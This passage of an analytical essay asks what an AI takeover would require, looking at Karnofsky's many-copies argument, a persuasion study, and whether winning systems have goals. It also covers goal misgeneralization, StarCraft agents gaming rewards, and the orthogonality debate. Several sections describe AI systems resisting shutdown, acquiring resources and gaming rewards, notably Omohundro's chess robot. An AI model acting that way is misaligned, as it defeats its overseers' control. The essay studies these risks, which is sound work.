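Several people who discussed *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggested that humans crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge over generations. A person raised by chimpanzees would have far less influence over the world than other people, despite having a human brain. Our species is about 200,000 years old but started farming only about 12,000 years ago. One participant, drawing on a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, pointed out that chimpanzees sometimes have better working memory than people and are better at some games that reward unpredictable play, but people are much better at learning from one another.

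Grace compared a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's power comes from other people's discoveries and from institutions, such as banks, that help strangers cooperate. If this is right, a machine somewhat cleverer than a person would also need humanity's accumulated knowledge, and a position from which to use it, to gain control. Grace expected AI systems to be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating, but noted that people might deny them property, legal rights and positions of trust.

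Yann LeCun drew the stronger conclusion that intelligence and dominance are independent. He argued that the smartest people don't dominate everyone else, and that political and business leaders often have staff smarter than themselves. In his view, some people have a drive to dominate because humans evolved as a social species with hierarchies, and orangutans lack it because they are clever but not social. He therefore expected that people could build very intelligent machines without this drive.

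This argument makes one claim about wanting control and another about being able to get it. Some evidence supports LeCun on ability. Grace cited rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Gaining control also depends on money, allies, reputation and official position, and a clever person may have none of these. But "independent" is too strong, since even by Grace's account elected representatives are somewhat smarter than average. Critics of LeCun add that AI systems would have advantages that clever people lack, such as the ability to copy themselves, and that dictators have often started out as trusted subordinates. They also argue that incompatible goals are enough to cause a conflict, even without a drive to dominate.

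In some contests, the less intelligent side has no disadvantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses. If neither swerves, both die. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel will beat a perfectly rational opponent, whose best remaining option is to swerve. A crude machine could win a confrontation this way if people knew that it could not back down. But it would gain only that one concession, and the same method would be disastrous against an opponent who also could not swerve.

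### Which abilities would a takeover require?

The forum essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes that people who worry about AI takeover should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have the relevant skills, which include predicting how individuals and groups will behave, persuading people, building coalitions, and making plans that last for years and can change with events.

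A strategically superhuman agent could take control from humanity even if it were hopeless at physically solving a Rubik's Cube, plumbing or surgery, because it could pay or persuade people to do these things. The essay therefore concludes that an agent could have takeover capacity without being an artificial general intelligence, as most people define the term.

But the remaining abilities are hardly narrow. Predicting how a parliament, a bank and a rival general will react requires knowledge of many subjects. Someone who hires a surgeon must still be able to tell a surgeon from a fraud. And an agent that keeps adjusting a plan for years, in unfamiliar circumstances, must be able to learn.

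The definition also accounts for an agent's circumstances. One critic of the essay imagined a harmless small agent running on a laptop with very little money. The author replied that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman, however well it reasons, because it can't act as effectively as the most capable human groups. The same program might therefore be able to take over with billions of dollars but not without them. The more a victory depends on such a head start, the weaker it is as evidence of the winner's intelligence. In the extreme case, people hand over power regardless of ability, as when Henry VI became king of England at nine months old.

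The *bullseye argument* against AI doom is also based partly on the difficulty of conquest. AI development might hit two targets: systems that don't want to kill or enslave everyone, and systems that could conquer the planet. According to the argument, developers will hit the first target before any system hits the second. Some eight billion humans already have general intelligence but can't conquer the planet, so general intelligence isn't enough for takeover, even if it turns out to be necessary.

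According to this argument, a system would probably fail at some essential part of the task. All people have mental flaws, and all complex software has bugs. Training tends to remove the flaws that interfere with a system's main work but can leave others in place. The chess champion Bobby Fischer, for example, believed in conspiracy theories, but this didn't affect his chess. If nobody trained a system to conquer the world, its remaining flaws could easily show up when it tried. It would also face questions that thinking alone can't settle, such as whether an untested technology works. Experiments would take time and might expose the system, and a failed attempt would alert everyone to the threat.

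One critic replied that developers will train systems for most of the relevant abilities anyway, because businesses want them. Running a multinational company requires planning, negotiation, research and managing a large organization, so it has much more in common with taking control of humanity than chess does. This is a good reply to the point about flaws, but it is a reason to expect broad systems, not to think that a narrow one could succeed.

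A defender of the argument thought that specialization would still make it hard for a single system to take control. The system would have to outdo other AI systems as well as people, and specialists might beat it in every area. The world's best triathlete would lose a relay race to a team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner. Grace made the related point that people will have AI tools too, so the ability a system needs to beat them keeps rising.

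Narrow systems might also win as a group, like the relay team. Suppose hundreds of specialized systems took control together, under a manager of only modest ability. The group would be competent at a wide range of tasks, and it would have to produce new specialists whenever its opponents changed their methods. It would therefore meet both parts of the definition of general intelligence, even though none of its components would.

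### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, makes the best-known argument that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. Earlier arguments, such as Nick Bostrom's, imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers" in areas such as strategy, persuasion and technological research. Karnofsky instead assumed a system that could do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more.

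Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Using another researcher's estimates of both amounts, Karnofsky calculated that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy more hardware, and might eventually outnumber people. Karnofsky argued that humanity would be in serious trouble if the copies coordinated against it.

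Many workers together can achieve what one brilliant individual can't. Grace pointed out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on it, and it still needed all those people and years. By the same reasoning, one AI system slightly cleverer than von Neumann could not outdo the world's scientists. But if 300 million copies of it each worked for a year, they would do 1,000 times as much work as 100,000 people do in three years. This comparison exaggerates the copies' advantage, because research also needs laboratories, materials and time for experiments, and copying a program doesn't multiply any of these.

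Karnofsky argues that AIs without superhuman ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, but his argument assumes that each copy can do nearly every kind of intellectual work that people do. Each copy is therefore a human-level general intelligence without a body. Three hundred million copies of KataGo could not take control from humanity, even if they ran a thousand times faster, because they can only play Go.

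The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs may be the closest historical example of victory through a few large advantages. The Spanish had steel, gunpowder and greater resistance to diseases that killed their opponents, and there is no reason to think they were more intelligent. But they also needed local allies and had to govern the territory afterward, which took a broad range of abilities.

Even a large group with broad abilities can't necessarily take control. Grace noted that large corporations seek power, have goals that differ from most people's, and can do things far beyond any individual's ability. They cause problems, but governments and other organized groups mostly keep them in check. One reason is that corporations consist of people, who don't all want the same thing. Karnofsky removes this restraint by assuming that the copies in his scenario would work together.

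### A measured win at persuasion

Most abilities involved in a takeover are hard to test, but researchers have measured persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

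The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group moved opinion relative to the control group and how much further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent about eight more hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

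Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuasion changed what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

The AI's lead seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

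This supports the view that a machine can beat people through speed and quantity, without understanding them any better than other people do. But tying with some of the world's best debaters at human speed still takes a very high level of skill. The models were also general-purpose systems following written instructions, rather than systems built for debating, so their victory is better evidence of broad ability than Deep Blue's was.

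These results are weaker evidence that AIs could build and lead a coalition. Persuading someone to think better of a policy is much easier than persuading a general to disobey orders. The AI's effect on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants had volunteered to talk to strangers, and the most they could lose was £1. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that the results may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust, or to face-to-face conversations.

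### The chess machine that leaves the board

A well-known thought experiment seems to combine a narrow purpose with the capacity to threaten humanity. In a 2008 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess robot could be dangerous (transcript in Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives a fuller version, in which the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players.

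If someone unplugs the chess robot, it can't win any more games, so it has a reason to prevent this. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both, by theft if necessary. It would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid harming people. Omohundro concluded that it would behave "like a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

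Whether such steps are worthwhile depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that it can win ten games a day, and that in 20 days there is a 10% chance that someone will unplug it for good. It could spend those 20 days securing its power supply instead of playing, which would reduce the risk to 1%. This would cost it 200 wins. In return, its chance of being around to play would rise by nine percentage points on each of the $D$ days that follow, so securing the power supply is worthwhile only if

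$$0.09 \times 10 \times D > 200$$

or when $D$ is more than about 222 days. A robot that cared only about the next three months should just play chess. Grace similarly observed that someone who mainly wants to win the timed game in front of them should not spend the time gathering resources.

Omohundro's robot has broad abilities despite its narrow goal. Deep Blue could only consider chess moves, so it never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it, and faster chips would not have changed this. To protect itself, the robot must understand that it is a machine that runs on electricity, predict what a worried engineer will do, and find an action away from the board that will stop the engineer. It would need even broader abilities to rob a bank.

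Omohundro assumed these abilities from the start. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to achieve its goal, and he was discussing systems that have become "sufficiently powerful". So the thought experiment illustrates how a system with broad abilities could use all of them for something as trivial as chess. It gives no reason to expect that being excellent at chess would lead a system to rob banks.

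Outside Go, a narrow system might learn a single trick by trial and error, such as how to disable a particular switch, just as the program that beat KataGo learned to capture rings of stones. But the trick would be useless as soon as an engineer went to the fuse box instead. To overcome people who keep trying new approaches, a system has to understand its situation well enough to find new responses, and a system that can do that is not narrow.

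### What a successful system could still lack

Seizing power suddenly might not require much general intelligence if human institutions had a weakness that could be exploited as reliably as KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones. Keeping power would be harder, because people, unlike KataGo, would study their defeat and try something else. They would also look for weaknesses in the new ruler, as researchers did with KataGo.

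A system that kept control for years against such opponents would have to solve many problems nobody had prepared it for. Few systems without general intelligence could do this, so keeping control would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence than winning any game. The evidence would be weaker if people had given the system its power or were making most of its decisions. A system could avoid further resistance by killing or permanently disarming everyone, but it would then have to keep its own power stations and factories running, which also takes many different abilities.

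Such a system could still fall short of people in many ways. It might have clumsy hands and no sense of smell, if it could hire people or control better robots. It might miscount objects in pictures, as leading models did on Humanity's First Exam, if it had time to check. It might even need much more practice than a person to learn a new skill, if it could practice in simulation or divide the work among many copies. Such practice would not help with events that happen only once, such as a rebellion unlike any before it.

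Lacking an ability would matter only if opponents could exploit the gap and the system could neither get help from others nor work around it. Many human rulers, for example, could not cook and relied on others to do it. By this standard, a system could hardly do without the ability to predict people, but it would have little need for a sense of humor or good taste in music.

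## Does a system that wins want anything?

People who lose to a chess program often say that it wanted their bishop or was trying to trap their king. Whether this is literally true depends on what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will probably make herself some, enjoy the thought of it, and keep thinking about it until she has it. In people these effects normally occur together, so we rarely need to ask which of them is essential to desire. A machine can have some of them without the others.

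### Three accounts of what a chess program wants

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) used a chess computer as his main example of something whose behavior we can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. An opponent facing a good program does best to assume that it has the goal of winning, work out the best move, and expect the computer to play it. Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. The opponent could in principle predict the moves by tracing the electricity through the computer's circuits or working through its program line by line, but against a good program both methods are hopeless. On this view, doubts about whether the computer "really" has desires are misplaced, because Dennett claims only that ascribing them explains and predicts what it does.

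By this standard, Deep Blue wanted to win, and so does KataGo most of the time. An opponent who expects KataGo to protect its stones will expect it to rescue a threatened ring of stones, but it often doesn't. Dennett allowed for such failures, since these predictions assume that the system is well designed.

This account makes desire depend partly on the observer. Someone patient enough to follow every step of Deep Blue's program could predict its moves without attributing desires to it. Dennett accepted this, and also called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial", because the machine only plays chess, unlike any person or animal. On a more common theory, desiring something means being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Deep Blue barely qualifies, because it had no beliefs about any actions except chess moves.

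Other accounts look at how the system came to act as it does. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning from reward. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, developed a related account of which machines have goals. A program that learns to label photographs receives the correct label after each attempt, and its answer has no effect on which photograph comes next. A program trained by reinforcement learning has to discover which actions lead to rewards later on. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it calculates an error:

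$$\delta = R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

$R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action available there, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose a chess program sacrifices its queen, a move it had valued at 0.2. The sacrifice earns nothing immediately, but it leads to a position where the best move has an estimated value of 0.8. With $\gamma = 1$, the error is $0 + 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so the program raises its estimate for the sacrifice. Over many games, credit for winning passes back from the checkmate to the moves that made it possible. The program then sacrifices its queen because of what the sacrifice leads to, and Butlin thinks this is enough for the program to have a goal.

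Deep Blue has no goal on this account, because it only planned with rules and an evaluation function that its engineers supplied. AlphaZero presumably does have one. Its algorithm was different from Q-learning, but it also learned the value of early moves from how games ended. A program that learned to copy AlphaZero's moves from a list of correct answers would play identically but have no goal. Butlin accepts that agency therefore depends on a system's history. A network that has stopped learning still counts as an agent, because past learning explains its present moves. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) goes further and argues that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model of their environment can act for reasons.

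Butlin doesn't claim that such a program has a goal in mind the way a person does. Critics of Schroeder's theory think it leaves out too much of what we ordinarily mean by desire. The theory implies that a creature could desire sunny days without feeling better when the sun came out or doing anything to make it come out.

Some philosophers hold that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. Galen Strawson defended this view by imagining creatures that could never act but would be pleased by some events and displeased by others, and so seem to have desires. A chess program is the reverse case, since it acts but, as far as anyone knows, isn't pleased by anything.

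In training, a reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the network, though the word can suggest something the system wants. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, points out that in a simple network this adjustment happens after the network has produced its output. The reward doesn't affect how the network processed that input, so it can't be a good or bad feeling about it. A better candidate for a feeling is AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning, which influences its choice of move. But that estimate would also have to be conscious to count as a feeling, and a high estimate is no evidence of consciousness.

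### The agent that ran past the coin

If a trained program does have a goal, that goal may not be what its developers rewarded. Training can reward only what a system does, and several different goals may lead it to do the same thing.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. A computer generated many different levels, so the agent had to learn to play well instead of memorizing moves. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

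Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles just as competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right, which had always led to the coin before. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

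In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. This is weak evidence that it still wanted the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. The baseline agent in the same experiment got it 55.50% of the time, and the small difference may be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

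Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent wanted to reach the wall by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the agent's network that estimated future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. Since the critic valued being at the wall most, the part that chose actions kept moving right regardless, and neither tracked the coin, it isn't clear that the agent wanted any one thing.

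The agent may have failed at the changed game because it was pursuing a different goal or because it played badly. To distinguish these failures, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable a system's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it had none. This is close to a quantitative version of Dennett's test. In a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a path leading efficiently to the wrong square came from a goal-directed system. The probability was about 7% for a system that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. KataGo's trouble with rings is probably a failure of ability, since no one has identified another goal that losing the ring would serve.

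Goal misgeneralization isn't inevitable. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In a replication by another team, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. But the developers had to know what to vary, which is easy in a game with one coin and much harder in most real tasks.

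A perfect score in the original game is therefore no evidence about whether the agent wants coins or wants to go right, because an agent with either goal would get the same score. The same is true of a win in any contest where different goals lead to the same moves.

### Winning without fighting

The CoinRun agent missed its reward, but other systems collect theirs without doing what their designers intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, many told by the researchers involved. Two accounts concern agents that each controlled one unit in small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II.

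Mikayel Samvelyan recalled that the agents received rewards for damaging enemy units or their shields. When an enemy had a shield that recharged, the agents repeatedly let it recover and attacked again instead of destroying the enemy when they could. They had only learned that each recharge meant more reward, though someone watching might have thought they were cruel.

Jakob Foerster described an earlier attempt, without the additional rewards, in which the agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle quite competently. Because the scores were rising, the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. The agents' side was winning, but the agents had not learned to fight or to want to fight.

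### What people want

Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Keys had been valuable only for opening chests, but collecting them had come to work like a final goal. Langosco and colleagues compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

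Evolution also gave each person many desires. For *Everyday temptations* (2012), 205 adults wore beepers for a week and reported 7,827 desires, or about 38 each. *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, which uses the same data, found that desires for sleep and sex were the most intense. Desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average, even though people think of both as addictive.

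AlphaZero has no competing desires. It can give up a piece for a better position, but both matter only because they affect its chance of winning. Hofstadter imagined a program that was bored with chess and wanted to discuss poetry, which would have needed a second desire to compete with the desire to win. AlphaZero also has no body to keep alive and no one's good opinion to lose.

Even if AlphaZero wants to win, it shares very little with a human player who wants to win, because the human probably wants many other things too. Decision theorists have proved that if a person's preferences are consistent enough, we can assign a number to each outcome and describe the person as always choosing the outcome with the highest number. In that sense, a person can have a single objective too. But a person's numbers would have to reflect the value of sleep, friendship, revenge and much else, each of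 which the person may want for its own sake, while AlphaZero's reflect only the results of games.

### Do language agents come closer?

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue, without claiming to have proved it, that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. They focus on language agents, which combine a language model with software that stores memories and makes plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each resident is a language agent with a written description of its occupation, relationships and goals. Each resident records its observations as sentences in a file, and every night it plans the next day.

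One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident met all the others, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent had a desire on most theories of desire, because a stored sentence described what it wanted, that sentence helped cause its behavior, and the behavior made sense in light of it. The main exceptions are theories that require pleasure or other conscious experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think such theories are too strict, because we can imagine someone who acts from duty without pleasure.

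The party planner is a better candidate for wanting something than Deep Blue, because it could choose among many ways of reaching its goal and change its plan when interrupted. But researchers wrote the goal into its description. If they had written that it wanted to prevent the party, the same language model would presumably have planned that instead. People also take on goals from others, but an employee asked to organize a party has their own reasons for agreeing.

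Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, argues that the behavior and inner workings of language agents, examined closely, give reason to doubt that they have the relevant kind of beliefs and desires. Veit objects to a different step, arguing in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that sentience should remain a requirement for wellbeing and that dropping it has stranger consequences than keeping it.

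On Butlin's account, a language model trained only to predict the next word has no goals, because its predictions in training don't affect the text it sees next. But developers now also train their models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, often on long tasks in which each action changes what the model faces next. By Butlin's standard, this makes current models better candidates for having goals than those of 2022. We can't infer from the training reward what any such goals are, for the same reason we couldn't in CoinRun.

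### Strength and moral standing

Whether a system wants anything may affect how people ought to treat it. On one common view, moral standing depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin describes sentience as arguably sufficient for moral standing and possibly necessary. Others think that preferences, desires and goals can be enough, even without consciousness. One objection, from the forum discussion *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI*, is that consciousness may be what gives us reason to care about others.

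Strength is not a criterion for moral standing in any of these accounts. A newborn baby has moral standing even though it can't defeat anyone. Almost everyone would say the malaria parasite has none, despite the number of people it kills. KataGo didn't gain moral standing when it became better than the best professionals, and it wouldn't lose any if someone found another way to beat it.

Some victories could still be indirect evidence of moral standing. A system that kept control of humanity for years would have to pursue goals as circumstances changed, so it would probably have moral standing if agency is enough. If sentience is required, the same victory would be much weaker evidence, because nobody knows whether that kind of planning requires feeling. Even if the system had moral standing, people could be justified in stopping it, as they are in stopping a human attacker.

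AI developers disagree about whether current models have moral standing. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it isn't sure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being with moral standing, but considers the question serious enough to warrant caution. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, criticized this position that September in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026), writing that AIs are not conscious and have no "innate preferences or underlying motivations". He also warned that a model trained to believe it might deserve rights could be impossible to control. That danger would exist whether or not the belief were true, so it isn't evidence that models lack moral standing.

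## Would a system intelligent enough to overpower humans reason its way to human morality?

A system that took control from humanity and kept it would probably have general intelligence. If so, it could learn everything people know about ethics, and it might notice mistakes that people have missed. Some philosophers expect that it would also come to care about doing right. Others think it could understand morality perfectly and be no more moved by it than a historian is by the rules of an extinct religion. Both sides expect the system to know a lot about morality, and they disagree mostly about whether that knowledge would motivate it to act morally.

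### Any intelligence with any goal

Bostrom (2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he held that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". On this view, a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any person's, could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

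"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" means the combinations are logically possible. Bostrom added that it may be hard in practice to give a superintelligence the goal its makers want.

The thesis also doesn't make all goals equally likely. A fair coin could land heads 100 times in a row, but the chance is about one in $10^{30}$. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the thesis means that great skill at reasoning about means and ends doesn't guarantee that a system will value human welfare or the objective moral good. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a machine that only wants to calculate digits of π than one with humanlike values, but that is a claim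 about engineering, separate from the thesis.

By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning, and finding the means to an end. Decision theory gives a simple model of an agent with this skill, which chooses the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

Here $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $s$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(s)$ is how much the agent values that outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose one action has a 90% chance of producing 1,000 paperclips and otherwise produces none, while another is certain to produce 500. An agent that values each paperclip at 1 will choose the first action, because its total is 900 rather than 500. An agent that values each at −1 will choose the second, because −500 is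 higher than −900. The two agents want opposite things, but they need the same knowledge and do the same arithmetic. Making either agent better at predicting outcomes would improve its $P$ without changing its $U$.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis with examples of this kind. One is AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations. AIXI would need infinite computing power, but Armstrong argued that superintelligent agents with nearly arbitrary goals are also physically possible.

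Critics reply that knowledge and values aren't separate in real minds. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation convenient for mathematics but highly unrealistic, because knowledge and values evolved together in living things. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that goals vary freely among evolved creatures, but it doesn't connect intelligence with morality, since a tiger's knowledge is also tied to its needs and much of it is about how to catch other animals.

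### Hume, and kindness that pays

The philosophical support for orthogonality goes back to David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions." *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) explains that you should change your beliefs when they don't fit the world, but when your desires don't fit the world, you can try to change the world instead. Learning facts may still change what you want as a means to something else. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, someone who wants gin and discovers that the glass contains gasoline no longer wants to drink from it, but still wants gin.

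If Hume was right, learning moral facts could not make a machine moral unless it already wanted to be. Bostrom pointed out that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent's other desires could be strong enough to override those beliefs, or an agent could be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Its mind could also be so alien that it had nothing we would recognize as beliefs and desires.

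Intelligence might still lead to kindness if kindness benefited the system. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, argued against relying on this. People often cooperate because they expect something in return, want a good reputation, or fear punishment. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Benevolence*, which Fox helped edit, says these incentives work on a machine only while people are roughly as powerful as it is. They would therefore fail on a system that can overpower humanity, because it would not need human rewards or fear human punishments. It might still need a good reputation among similarly powerful machines, but they might not care how it treated people.

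People who at first value others for more selfish reasons also sometimes come to value them for their own sake. Fox and Shulman thought a powerful machine was unlikely to change this way, because an agent that replaces its final goals is usually less likely to achieve the original ones. The argument depends on the machine already having definite final goals that don't include kindness.

### The case that moral truth would motivate

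Immanuel Kant, who opposed Hume on this question, held that reason requires us to be moral. Roughly, you may act only on principles you could will everyone to follow. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises and they would no longer secure a loan. Kant therefore saw the dishonest borrower as making a kind of mistake in reasoning.

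In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered machines that design ever more intelligent machines. If intelligence brings rationality and, as Kant held, rationality brings morality, then an explosion of intelligence would also bring an explosion of morality. Chalmers was more sympathetic to Hume, and he noted that Kant's "rationality" may be a special kind that already includes morality. A machine could then be excellent at science and strategy without being rational in Kant's sense.

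Bostrom made the same distinction using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. His indifference is arguably irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning how to get what he wants.

The case for a moral superintelligence doesn't have to rely on Kant's own system. A modern version has four premises:

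1. There are objective moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would discover these truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. That motivation is strong enough to overcome the system's other goals.

If all four are true, a sufficiently intelligent system will act morally. Moral antirealists reject premise 1, and moral skeptics reject premise 2. In his reply, Bostrom also denies premise 2 for intelligence in his sense, because a brilliant planner might lack some faculty needed to grasp moral truths fully. Hume's followers think a belief can't motivate anyone without a desire, so those who treat moral judgments as beliefs reject premise 3. Others accept premise 3 and conclude that moral judgments express desires or attitudes rather than beliefs about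 objective facts, so they usually reject premise 1 instead. Many moral realists also reject premise 3, because they think someone can know that an act is wrong and not care. A person can therefore believe in objective morality and still accept the orthogonality thesis.

Internalists disagree about premise 4. Dung (2024) points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that many of them think other motives can override a moral one, or that moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine might not meet either condition.

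Dung also cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, which studies the nature of morality, 65% accepted or leaned toward realism and 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. The true figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

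Dung then grants the strongest form of internalism and argues that it still wouldn't protect anyone. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give wise advice but feel no inclination to do what is right. Internalists accept that such people can exist, but say that the professor isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong and is only using the word the way other people use it. In the same way, a superintelligence might state that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Internalism implies only that its statement was not a genuine moral judgment.

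This shows that premise 2 is ambiguous. Discovering moral truths could mean only being able to give the right answers. Intelligence may well be enough for that, but premise 3 doesn't apply to it. Premise 3 does apply if discovering moral truths means making moral judgments in the internalist's sense, but then we need a reason to think that intelligence alone produces judgments that motivate. Torturers, who often understand pain very well and use that knowledge, seem to be a counterexample to one possible defense, that anyone who fully understood what agony is like would want to prevent it.

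The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suggested that responsiveness to evidence and responsiveness to ethically relevant facts may depend on each other, and pointed to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, engineers could not easily remove one without damaging the other. Dung replies that moral reasoning, however good, doesn't give an agent a motive to act on it. But Railton's "responsiveness" may include some motivation. If a system learning to understand people also learned to hesitate before hurting them, its knowledge and its motives would develop together. This would make moral superintelligences more likely without making immoral ones impossible, so it is compatible with a strict reading of the orthogonality thesis.

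Dung cites reinforcement learning as evidence that goals and abilities are independent. Developers can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward that isn't too rare, and some game-playing systems have collected points by moving in circles forever. Dung treats the reward as setting the system's final goal, but the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun shows that a system may learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Dung also leaves open whether training on any reward at all could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only some rewards could, those abilities would indirectly limit the goals a system could have.

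### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

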